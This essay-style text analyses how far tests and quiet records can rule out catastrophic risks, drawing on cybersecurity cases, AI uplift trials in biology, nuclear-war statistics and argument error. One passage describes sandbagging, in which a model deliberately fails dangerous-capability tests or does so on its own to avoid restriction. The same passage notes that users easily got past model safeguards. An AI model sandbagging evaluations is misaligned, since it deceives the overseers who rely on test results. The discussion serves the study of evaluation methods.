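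Anyone could have counted those connections before 2010. There was also public evidence that hackers could do physical damage, because a US government laboratory had wrecked a large diesel generator in a 2007 test using only computer commands. It was a mistake to treat isolation as a barrier nobody could cross without checking that the systems were in fact isolated, though it would have been reasonable to say that isolation made an attack harder.

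Still, Stuxnet took expert knowledge of one particular plant and very likely the resources of at least one state, so it is poor evidence that anyone with a laptop can destroy a factory. Iran replaced the broken centrifuges and kept enriching uranium.

### Cloudflare's Heartbleed challenge

On 7 April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a bug in encryption software used by a large share of the world's websites. It let outsiders read small pieces of a server's memory, which might contain passwords. People also worried that it might expose a site's private key, the secret used to prove its identity. Anyone who stole the key could impersonate the site even after its owner had fixed the bug.

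Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, tried to steal a private key from its own test server and failed. It published its reasoning on 11 April in *Answering the Critical Question* (2014). The company began by acknowledging that its failure to get a key did not prove that it was impossible, but concluded that the theft was "at least extremely hard and, likely, impossible" on most servers of the kind it used. Silicon UK's *Private Keys Can Be Pilfered With Heartbleed Exploits* reports that others in the security community also doubted that keys could be stolen.

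Cloudflare then put a deliberately vulnerable website online and invited the public to steal its key. Fedor Indutny, a software engineer, and Ilkka Mattila, a Finnish government security specialist, both succeeded about nine hours later. The company added the note "It turns out we were wrong" to the top of its article.

Cloudflare had reasoned carefully, but its test was not demanding enough. Its post *The Heartbleed Aftermath* explains that the test server was a local machine with little traffic, and that a busy server is much more likely to leave traces of the key where the bug can reach them. The challenge site was busy. Cloudflare's failure to find a key on a quiet server had therefore told it little about real websites.

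Cloudflare had reason to hope its keys were safe, because it feared that replacing so many at once could overwhelm the organisations that issue website certificates. But it began replacing them before it knew the test's result, and it gave strangers a fair chance to prove it wrong, so the false reassurance lasted only hours. Few organisations can arrange such a test, and nobody could use an open competition to test whether a pandemic can be started.

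### Cyber war and the cyber Pearl Harbor

Warnings about computer attacks have a poor record too. In 1991 the security writer Winn Schwartau told the US Congress that an "electronic Pearl Harbor" was waiting to happen. Officials repeated the comparison for decades. In October 2012 Defence Secretary Leon Panetta warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that would cause physical destruction and loss of life. By December 2026 nothing on that scale had happened.

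The political scientist Thomas Rid had predicted this in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, a 2011 article that he later expanded into a book. Rid started from the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz's account, in which an act of war has to be violent or potentially violent, be a means of forcing an opponent to do something, and have a political purpose. Rid found no computer attack that met all three conditions. The attacks on record were sabotage, espionage or subversion, and he argued that computers often let people pursue these old aims with less violence than before. For instance, Stuxnet broke machines that someone might otherwise have bombed.

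John Stone, another scholar of war, replied that war requires force but not necessarily death, so destroying property by computer could qualify. This is partly a dispute about the word "war", but Rid's factual claim has held up well. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems, including some that the Ukrainian army relied on, but missiles and artillery caused nearly all of the destruction that followed.

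Rid's argument is less reassuring than it may seem, because ruling out cyber war does not rule out very costly cyberattacks. In June 2017 a program called NotPetya, which the American and British governments blamed on the Russian military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion for its losses, and its insurers refused to pay on the grounds that the attack was an act of war. A New Jersey court sided with Merck, and by Rid's definition of war it was probably right.

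The warnings of a cyber Pearl Harbor gave no date, so years without an attack could not prove them wrong. They may also have prompted some of the spending that prevented such an attack, although nobody can measure how much. In November 2026, the NCSC made a more testable forecast when it predicted AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. People will be able to check this by the end of 2028, but the headline doesn't specify the damage, so a very minor attack could make it true.

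### Claude Mythos Preview

Until recently, it was reasonable to think that AI gave attackers little help. Garfinkel and Dafoe wrote in 2019 that people still consistently found flaws that automated tools missed. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was no better than existing tools at exploiting flaws, an early case of a developer arguing that its model lacked a dangerous ability. Fox recalls in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the 2025 International AI Safety Report still discussed the risk of AI cyberattacks in largely hypothetical terms. The 2026 edition described real incidents, including attacks in which state-level groups used AI for part of the work.

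On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software first. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that the model had found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser without human direction.

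Some people suspected that the Claude Mythos Preview announcement was marketing. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes an expert who thought it "smells overhyped", partly because outsiders could not evaluate the model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was able to evaluate it, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a step up from earlier models, with significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. The advance was not a complete surprise, since models had shown sophisticated hacking skills throughout 2025, as IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* points out.

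In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* and reached a mixed verdict. It distinguished finding a flaw from developing an *exploit*, a way to use the flaw. On a combined index of about fifteen tests, most of them about exploits, Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months.

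The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million of free use of the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent that much on them. In curl, one of the most heavily checked pieces of software in the world, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, but other AI tools had already checked the code.

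Sceptics also pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview on several tests, and that GPT-5.5's release had caused no disaster. Epoch AI found that some sceptics were looking at results from an early version of Mythos, and that several of the tests were too easy to distinguish between the best models.

Epoch AI's distinction between finding flaws and writing exploits is useful for anyone arguing from defender advantage. Finding flaws helps both sides, and in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, enough of it eventually favours defenders. Exploits mainly help attackers, although defenders can use them to confirm that a suspected flaw is real. The clearest advance was in writing exploits, the skill that helps defenders less. Epoch AI concluded that if such models became widely available, organisations would have to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful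 attacks.

### How much a head start is worth

Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders an advantage by giving them the tool first. How long that advantage lasts depends partly on *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued in June that these models were catching up so quickly that restricting Mythos hardly mattered. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put recent open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months.

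Is six months enough? Suppose that a restricted model finds a flaw, the software's maker releases a fix the same day, and attackers get an equally good open-weight model six months later. Suppose also that the owners of the affected systems install the fix at a steady rate, so that half of the remaining systems get it in each fixed period:

share still exposed = ½ ^ (months since the fix ÷ months it takes to patch half)

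If owners patch half of the remaining systems every two months, 12.5% of systems are still exposed when the attackers catch up after six months. If it takes two years to patch half, 84% are still exposed at that point.

A longer head start would help the fast group much more than the slow one. After a year, 1.6% of the fast group would still be exposed, compared with 71% of the slow group. The slow group would need six years to get down to 12.5%.

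Averages can hide this. Suppose 900,000 of a million systems are in the fast group and 100,000 are in the slow one. After a year, about 85,000 systems, or 8.5% of the total, are still exposed. About 71,000 of those are in the slow group, so about 71% of that group is still exposed. If the slow group includes the hospitals and water companies, the most dangerous part of the problem is still largely unsolved.

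The example favours defenders because it assumes attackers learn nothing from the fix. Epoch AI reported at the end of October that an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them. Even people who install every update immediately may be exposed to flaws like these for a while.

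Defenders may therefore do better to spend money on responding faster than on finding more flaws. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) compares a defender who can pay for both with one who can pay only to find more flaws. When attacks are very cheap, the first defender puts all of its extra money into faster response. This cuts the expected time that its systems spend compromised by about 60% and its total costs by more than a third. Those figures come from a mathematical model with chosen parameters, so the direction of the effect is more useful than its size.

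### The lattice results of November 2026

Cryptographers state how much work an attack would take, a habit the rest of computer security could copy. Much of today's encryption relies on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. Governments are replacing it with *post-quantum* methods, and the main ones rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Some lattices have extra structure, which makes encryption more efficient but may also make it easier to attack.

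On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a new attack on some structured-lattice problems. Two standards from NIST, the US standards agency, rely on lattices of this kind. Anthropic had shown the work two weeks earlier to several outside cryptographers, who published their review, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), on the same day as the attack. They found that the attack does not break the NIST standards. Even for the smallest versions, it would take a quantum computer far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) operations, compared with about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

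The reviewers tried to present the attack at its strongest. They used AI models to help improve it before estimating the resources it would need, and made assumptions that favoured the attacker. Konopinski's team had similarly exaggerated the dangers when it studied whether the atmosphere could ignite. The reviewers also explained that the attack still mattered because, if engineers enlarged these systems in a certain way, their resistance to quantum computers would grow much more slowly than experts had believed.

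The enormous margin applies only to the attack that Anthropic found. CIRG expected researchers to improve it soon, and said the key question was whether they would make the standards easier to break. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum method for digital signatures that was not yet protecting any real systems. Confidence in older guarantees about lattices has also fallen. The cr.yp.to blog (2026), by the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein, criticises a 2012 paper that claimed "very strong hardness guarantees" for one kind of lattice encryption. The proof assumed that problems about a related family, ideal lattices, were hard, and Bernstein writes that no expert would now rely on them as a foundation for security. Bernstein has helped design competing systems, but his point is sound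 because a proof can't be more certain than its assumptions.

CIRG recommended that organisations keep moving to post-quantum encryption. Waiting would have left them with older systems that a quantum computer could break far more easily. It also suggested choosing the strongest version that each use allows, combining methods that depend on different mathematics, and designing systems so that engineers can quickly replace a broken part. NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards, urged organisations to speed up the move, and called for experts to re-evaluate their projections.

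*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that in the same week, three US agencies disclosed "recent discoveries" by AI companies affecting some encryption now in use, and said these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Whitehouse confirmed that at least one discovery was real and separate from the lattice work, and did not expect criminals to be able to use it. Nobody said which methods were affected or how much work an attack would take. There may be good reasons for secrecy, but without those details outsiders can't check the claim as they can check CIRG's.

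Ruling out an "immediate" threat is also little reassurance to someone whose secrets have to last for thirty years. The US National Security Agency says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later, so they may already have a copy of those secrets.

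## Reading a test or a quiet record that shows no danger

Cloudflare's engineers searched for a private key, didn't find one, and nearly called stealing one impossible. Many arguments for ruling out a danger rest on similar evidence, either a test that found no danger or years in which nothing happened. People can often calculate how much either should reassure them.

### Statistical power

Suppose researchers give an AI model to half of a group of volunteers and compare the two halves. Chance will produce some difference between them. By convention, researchers call a difference *statistically significant* if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. A test has a *null result* if the difference is not statistically significant.

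A study's *power* is its probability of producing a significant result if a real effect of a stated size exists. *Replication of null results* explains that a study with 80% power will miss a real effect of that size 20% of the time, and that a null result becomes more ambiguous as power falls. The same study may be almost certain to detect a tenfold improvement but likely to miss a doubling, so calling it well powered means little without stating the effect size.

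Power also gives the likelihood ratio of a null result:

likelihood ratio = (1 − power) / (1 − false-positive rate)

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a model gives attackers dangerous help. A test with a 5% false-positive rate then finds nothing. The analyst's new estimate should depend on the test's power:

| Power of the test | Chance of danger after a null result |
|---|---|
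| 20% | 26.5% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 80% | 8% |
| 95% | 2% |

In the first row, the prior odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 0.80 / 0.95 gives odds of 0.36, or a probability of 26.5%. Even if the test took months, it should lower the analyst's estimate by less than four percentage points.

### The rule of three

Sometimes there is no comparison to make, only a count of zero. Doctors face this when a new drug has harmed nobody in a trial. If the drug really harmed one patient in a hundred, the chance that 300 patients in a row would escape is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Doctors who see no harm in 300 patients can therefore exclude, with 95% confidence, any risk above 1%. The general rule for *n* independent trials without an event is:

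95% upper bound ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The shortcut works well when *n* is above 30.

According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require companies to use this rule, which first appeared in the medical literature in 1975. The rule also applies to subgroups, so if only 30 of the 300 patients were over 80, the bound for that group is 10%. The bound is the highest risk that is plausible given the data, not an estimate of the risk, so the rule can make a side effect that nobody has seen look more common than it is.

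*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. In 1989, dividing three by the millions of people who had eaten British beef would have given a very small but worthless upper bound on the risk, because too little time had passed for many of them to fall ill.

### Eighty years without nuclear war

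Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If we count each of the roughly 80 years since as a trial, the upper bound on the annual risk is 3/80, or a little under 4%. An annual risk of 4% would make a nuclear war about 96% likely over the next 80 years, so the record rules out only risks that almost everyone would call intolerable.

It does little to separate the lower ones:

| Annual risk of nuclear war | Chance of 80 years without one |
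|---|---|
| 4% | 4% |
| 2% | 20% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 92% |

One analyst might put the risk of nuclear war at 1% a year and another at 0.1%. Their estimates differ by a factor of ten, but 80 years without nuclear war favour the lower one by only about two to one. Martin Hellman, an engineer who applies reliability analysis to nuclear deterrence, considers a risk as low as one in 100 million a year. The same record favours that figure over 0.1% by less than 1.1 to 1.

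The calculation assumes that the risk was the same every year and that the years were independent. The first assumption is false, since 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, was more dangerous than 1995. The bound still holds for the average risk over the period, but not for next year's risk, which could be well above the average. The second assumption matters more. If the same leaders, alliances and warning systems kept the peace for decades at a time, 80 years contain far fewer than 80 independent trials.

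It may make more sense to count crises. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) notes that there have been only a handful since 1945. Even if ten crises could have led to nuclear war and none did, the exact version of the rule would exclude only a risk above 26% per crisis. A count also leaves out differences between crises. Hellman points out that a cooling pump either works or fails, whereas crises vary by degrees, and analysts often struggle to judge which of two was more dangerous.

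The count also starts just after the only nuclear attacks in history. The Carnegie Endowment gives a reason to treat those attacks as a special case. Japan didn't know that nuclear weapons existed, so the United States couldn't have coerced it into surrender by threatening to use them. This is a reasonable argument for leaving out 1945, but the analyst has to state it, because the choice changes the count from one war to none.

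The long peace is not enough to show that the risk has fallen, though some people argue that it is. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) tests a similar claim about large wars of all kinds. It simulates the years from 1823 to 2003 many times, holding the risk of war constant. In 62% of the simulated histories, there was a 64-year stretch in which five or fewer large wars began, making it at least as peaceful as the real period from 1940 to 2003. A constant risk would therefore usually produce a peace like the real one. The risk may still have fallen, but showing that takes other evidence, such as a reason to think that leaders now behave differently in a crisis. A quiet record is even weaker evidence about a war that would kill everybody, because nobody would be left to observe a record that included one. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom,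 2005) makes this argument about disasters that would destroy the Earth.

### The Active Site trial

Researchers can run experiments to see whether AI helps people with a task. The most demanding public test of this kind in biology took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters switched off.

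The volunteers had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five laboratory tasks using low-risk materials. Three core tasks together represented the kind of skill needed to make a virus. The volunteers received training only in safety and, for four hours, in how to use AI models. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from, and the team had published its main measure of success before the volunteers started.

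Five of the 76 people without AI (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, as did four of the 77 with AI (5.2%). The AI group succeeded about four-fifths as often, a *risk ratio* of 0.79, but the difference was far from statistically significant.

A fair headline would be that AI didn't help novices finish the work, but the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from 0.24 to 2.62. A 95% *confidence interval* comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of studies, and it shows roughly which effects fit the data. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found that even people with advanced statistical training commonly misread these intervals as statements about where the true value probably lies.

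This interval includes the possibilities that AI cuts the success rate by three-quarters, leaves it unchanged or doubles it, but it excludes a tripling. Active Site acknowledges in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants can swing the result.

The trial's size seemed adequate when it was planned. The team had expected 18.8% of the volunteers to succeed without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people per group would have given the trial a 90% chance of detecting that difference, which amounts to about 17 extra successes in the AI group. But the success rate without AI was under 7%, so doubling it would have added only about five successes. With the standard two-sided test, a trial would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6% to 12%.

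After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI raised the success rate on a "typical" task of this sort by a factor of 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). Unlike the first interval, these two show where the true value probably lies, if the model's assumptions are right.

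Other measures also leaned towards AI helping. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. On the easiest core task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. Partial progress is easier to measure because more people achieve it, but it's less relevant to a catastrophe because someone who gets most of the way through a necessary task still hasn't completed it.

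### What the trial should do to an analyst's estimate

Hong and colleagues calculate that, because so few people succeeded without AI, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling. After the null result, an analyst who had given a doubling a 30% chance should therefore lower that to about 22%. If the analyst had given a tripling a 30% chance, that should fall to about 11%.

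Those figures use only the fact that the result wasn't significant and leave out that the AI group did slightly worse. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, recommends likelihood ratios and several other methods to biologists who want to show that an effect is absent. The trial's counts are about 2.6 times as probable if AI made no difference as if it doubled the success rate, when each hypothesis is given the underlying success rate that best fits the counts. That ratio would lower the analyst's probability of a doubling from 30% to about 14%.

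Another of Halsey's methods, the *equivalence test*, requires researchers to name the smallest effect that would matter and then check whether the data exclude it. By that standard, the trial supports the claim that mid-2025 models did not triple novices' success. The trial doesn't exclude a doubling, so it supports the claim that the models gave no worrying help only if a doubling would not be worrying. A company should decide how large an effect would matter before it sees the result, because afterwards it will be tempted to pick a threshold that the data exclude.

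The trial measured the success rate of novices with AI much better than it measured the effect of AI. Four successes in 77 give a 95% interval from about 1% to 13%. This rate may matter more than the ratio for a claim that novices can't complete a pathway. It applies to people who had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and who didn't have to combine the tasks into one continuous project. A real attacker would usually face harder conditions in these respects, but might have more than eight weeks.

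The result doesn't cover experts. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes in a post for the AI evaluation group METR that the trial directly tested only one kind of threat, a novice doing laboratory work with AI. Trials of expert teams will be much harder to run, partly because success is harder to define in original research.

### What the forecasters expected

Before the results were available, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports their predictions. The table also includes the rates that the trial's designers assumed.

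| | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trial's designers | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were furthest off, although they knew the most about the work. Like the scientists who made horsepox, they may have found it hard to imagine lacking their own skills. There were only 17 virologists, so the comparison between groups is rough.

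The trial was strong evidence against these forecasts, though weak evidence about the size of AI's effect. If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, we would expect about 21 people in the AI group to finish, but only four did.

The forecasters had also estimated the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. When 65 of them answered again after seeing the results, their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 did not change them and nine raised them.

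That is a modest change for forecasters who had just been badly wrong about the trial, but it's defensible because an outbreak could also start with a laboratory accident or a skilled attacker, and the trial studied neither. The forecasters also thought much better results for novices would raise the risk only moderately. If a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, their median estimate of the outbreak's probability would be 0.7%. Their estimates were also much closer together after the trial. Parry and colleagues describe this as growing consensus, but the forecasters had seen each other's answers as well as the results, so some may have just moved towards the group.

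### Why AI helped so much more on a computer

A second study, using models from roughly the same period, seems to contradict the first. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% for novices with only the internet and just over 17% for novices with AI, roughly three and a half times as high. The paper describes the novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds. On three of the four problem sets that experts had also attempted, the novices with AI beat the experts.

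The study was small, with 57 participants, and the ten who did most of the written problems alternated between working with AI and without it instead of being assigned at random. But the effect is too large to explain by chance.

Both results can be right, because Zhang and colleagues measured correct answers and Active Site measured finished laboratory work. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests that anyone reading an AI safety test ask what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* compares the two studies and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. An analyst should therefore use the computer study for the planning steps of a pathway and the laboratory trial for the practical ones. Applying the 4.16 figure to a whole pathway would exaggerate the danger, while relying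 on the null result for the planning steps would understate it.

AI made no clear difference on a long virology problem for which the researchers had given everyone the most important published paper. Zhang and colleagues think this changed the task from finding the right literature to reading it. If so, part of AI's advantage came from finding information, and that advantage would shrink for anyone who already had the right documents.

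Poor planning, and not only a lack of tacit knowledge, may explain why many of the laboratory volunteers failed. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the volunteers' notebooks and conversations with the models. One core task began with a planning step that volunteers could do entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group got the first part of this step right but only 12 completed the whole task, so the physical work looked like the obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked. Up to 41% of those 29 therefore completed the task, about twice the rate that the original count implied. Nobody knows whether the others would have done as well with a better plan.

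The models had often given wrong advice, especially when volunteers asked poor questions. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. Before this analysis, Parry and colleagues' forecasters predicted that only 7% of novices would succeed with AI if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The notebooks are a reason to think those forecasts may be too low.

### When a test cannot see the danger

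A larger trial is less likely to miss a real effect by chance. But if something in the design hides what a model can do, testing ten times as many people will only make the wrong estimate more precise.

People may not know how to get the best out of a model. In the computer study, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, and both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. More practice might help, although volunteers who used the models more didn't do noticeably better. Even expert testers can miss what a model knows. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave current models the records from 20 real laboratory projects and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best two met only about 41% of the criteria for a good choice, but one-sentence hints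 showed that the models already had much of the knowledge they needed. An attacker with some experience could supply such hints.

A model may also refuse to answer. When Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven models for RAND in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, the leading closed models often refused the riskier questions, or a filter blocked them. If testers mark refusals as wrong answers, the score reflects both the model's ability and its refusals, so a low score gives no assurance about an attacker who can get around the refusals. That may not be hard, because nearly 90% of the AI users in Zhang and colleagues' study reported no difficulty with the models' safeguards. To measure ability, testers should switch the safeguards off, as Active Site did, and test them separately.

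A model could do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Experiments have shown that a model can follow instructions to fail tests of dangerous abilities while performing normally on others. It might also do this without instructions if it could tell that a high score would lead its developer to restrict it. A more capable model would be better at hiding its ability, so low scores could become less informative as the danger grows. Testers can check for sandbagging by briefly training the model on similar tasks and seeing whether its score rises by more than the training should explain.

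Even a small chance of such a blind spot matters. Take the analyst who began at 30% and ran a test with 95% power. Suppose there is a 10% chance that, if the model is dangerous, the test can't detect it at all. The chance of a null result from a dangerous model is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 14.5%, and the analyst should end at about 6% instead of 2%. Neither adding volunteers nor repeating the test could bring the figure below about 4%, unless the repeat had different blind spots.

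Test results can also become outdated, sometimes within weeks. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeatedly asking the same models the same 542 biology questions. Refusals can change from one day to the next, and one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless questions rose from about 37% to 57% in early November 2026. A developer can change a model's safeguards without changing its name, so a test report should give the date as well as the model.

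Laboratory trials go out of date faster than researchers can run them. Active Site's trial took a team of four more than a year to prepare and run, and cost $1.9 million. Four new leading models came out while the volunteers were still working. Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker computer tests that companies use before each release are still a good guide. He accepts that a company would sometimes release a model before the next trial showed that it needed stronger safeguards. The company could then strengthen them if it still controlled the model, but not for an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

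## Allowing for an error in the argument itself

An argument can overlook something, just as a laboratory trial can. When an analyst calculates that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening, that figure leaves out the chance that the analyst made a mistake. For very small risks, the chance of a mistake is usually much larger than the calculated risk.

An *argument error* is a flaw in the theory, model or calculation behind a risk estimate. The estimate itself does not include the chance of such a flaw, and in 2008 Ord and colleagues worked out how to allow for it.

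### The formula

Let X be the catastrophe, and let A be the statement that the argument is sound. Analysts report P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe given that the argument is sound, but the reader wants P(X), the probability whether or not it is sound.

The catastrophe can happen while the argument is sound or while it is flawed, and these cases don't overlap:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

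Multiplying conditional probabilities, as with the steps of a pathway, gives the formula:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

P(A) is the chance that the argument is sound, and P(not A) is the chance that it is flawed, so they add up to 1. P(X | not A) is the chance of the catastrophe if the argument is flawed.

In Ord and colleagues' example, a report puts the risk at one in a billion, or 10⁻⁹. The argument looks solid, so the reader allows only one chance in a thousand that it is flawed. The reader also thinks the catastrophe would be unlikely even then, and again says one in a thousand:

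P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The total probability of catastrophe is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported one in a billion. Almost all of it comes from the second term, which covers the case where the argument is wrong, so refining the reported figure further would barely change the total.

The correction matters only for tiny risks. If the report had put the risk at 10%, the same two numbers would have changed it to 9.99%.

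Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how often arguments are flawed. Journals had retracted about six biomedical papers per 100,000, but by one statistical model's estimate, the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if all journals' papers were scrutinized as closely as those in the leading ones. Hospital studies found errors in about 1–2% of drug doses, even though staff had good reason to be careful. These rates are a rough guide to the reliability of a physicist's safety argument. Retractions leave out flaws that nobody notices, but many flaws don't change a paper's conclusion. One in a thousand is a reasonable but rough guess at the chance that a carefully checked argument is flawed.

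### Theory, model and calculation

To predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer starts with a theory of gravity, then builds a model by deciding which bodies to include and estimating their positions, speeds and masses, and finally does the calculation. Ord and colleagues point out that an argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculation.

NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because of a calculation error in which one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. Castle Bravo's designers made an error in their model when they left out a reaction. As an example of a failure of theory, Ord and colleagues cite the Victorian physicist Lord Kelvin, who calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, when it is about 4.5 billion. Kelvin didn't know about radioactivity, which heats the planet from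 inside.

In 1895 Kelvin's former assistant John Perry showed that the Earth could be far older if heat moved more easily through its interior than Kelvin had assumed. Geophysicists now think this assumption contributed more to Kelvin's underestimate of the Earth's age than his not knowing about radioactivity. If so, the error was mainly in his model, and he could have corrected it.

If T, M and C stand for an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation, the chance that the argument is sound is:

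P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

"Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose, as Newton's theory is for predicting the paths of most asteroids. Suppose a reader is 99.9% confident that the theory is adequate, 99% that the model is adequate and 99% that the calculation is correct. The argument then has about a 2.1% chance of being flawed. Removing all doubt about the calculation would only reduce that to 1.1%, nearly all of it from the model. After one careful check of the calculation, further effort is therefore better spent on the model.

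### Strangelets at Brookhaven

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together. That July, Scientific American printed a reader's letter asking whether it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but mentioned another speculative danger, the strangelet. A Sunday Times headline soon read, "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the laboratory's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a report before the end of the month.

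Ordinary nuclei are made of two kinds of quark, up and down. A *strangelet* is a hypothetical lump of matter that also contains a third kind, the strange quark. The committee's report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, lists four conditions for a disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do harm, the collider would have to be able to make such a lump, and the lump would have to be negatively charged. A negative strangelet could attract nuclei, absorb them and keep growing until it had turned the Earth into a ball about 200 metres across. A positive one would collect electrons and come to rest harmlessly. Specialists thought each of the four conditions unlikely.

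The physicists also wanted evidence that depended less on theory, so they turned to cosmic rays, fast particles that have been hitting things in space for billions of years. If these collisions could cause a catastrophe, one should have happened already. Piet Hut and Martin Rees had used this argument in 1983 against the possibility of *vacuum decay*, in which a violent collision tips empty space into a different state and destroys everything in an expanding bubble. They estimated that there had been about 10⁴⁷ comparable natural collisions whose effects could have reached us by now. RHIC would add about 2 × 10¹¹ in ten years, so its chance of starting vacuum decay seemed to be below 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

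For strangelets, the main evidence of safety was the Moon's survival, but collisions on the Moon differ from those at RHIC. The Moon has no atmosphere to shield it, and iron nuclei from space have struck iron nuclei on its surface about 10²⁸ times without destroying it. Those cosmic rays hit nuclei that are standing still, so any strangelet they make flies on at nearly the speed of light and probably breaks up when it hits something else. RHIC's two beams meet head-on and could leave a strangelet almost at rest, and therefore intact.

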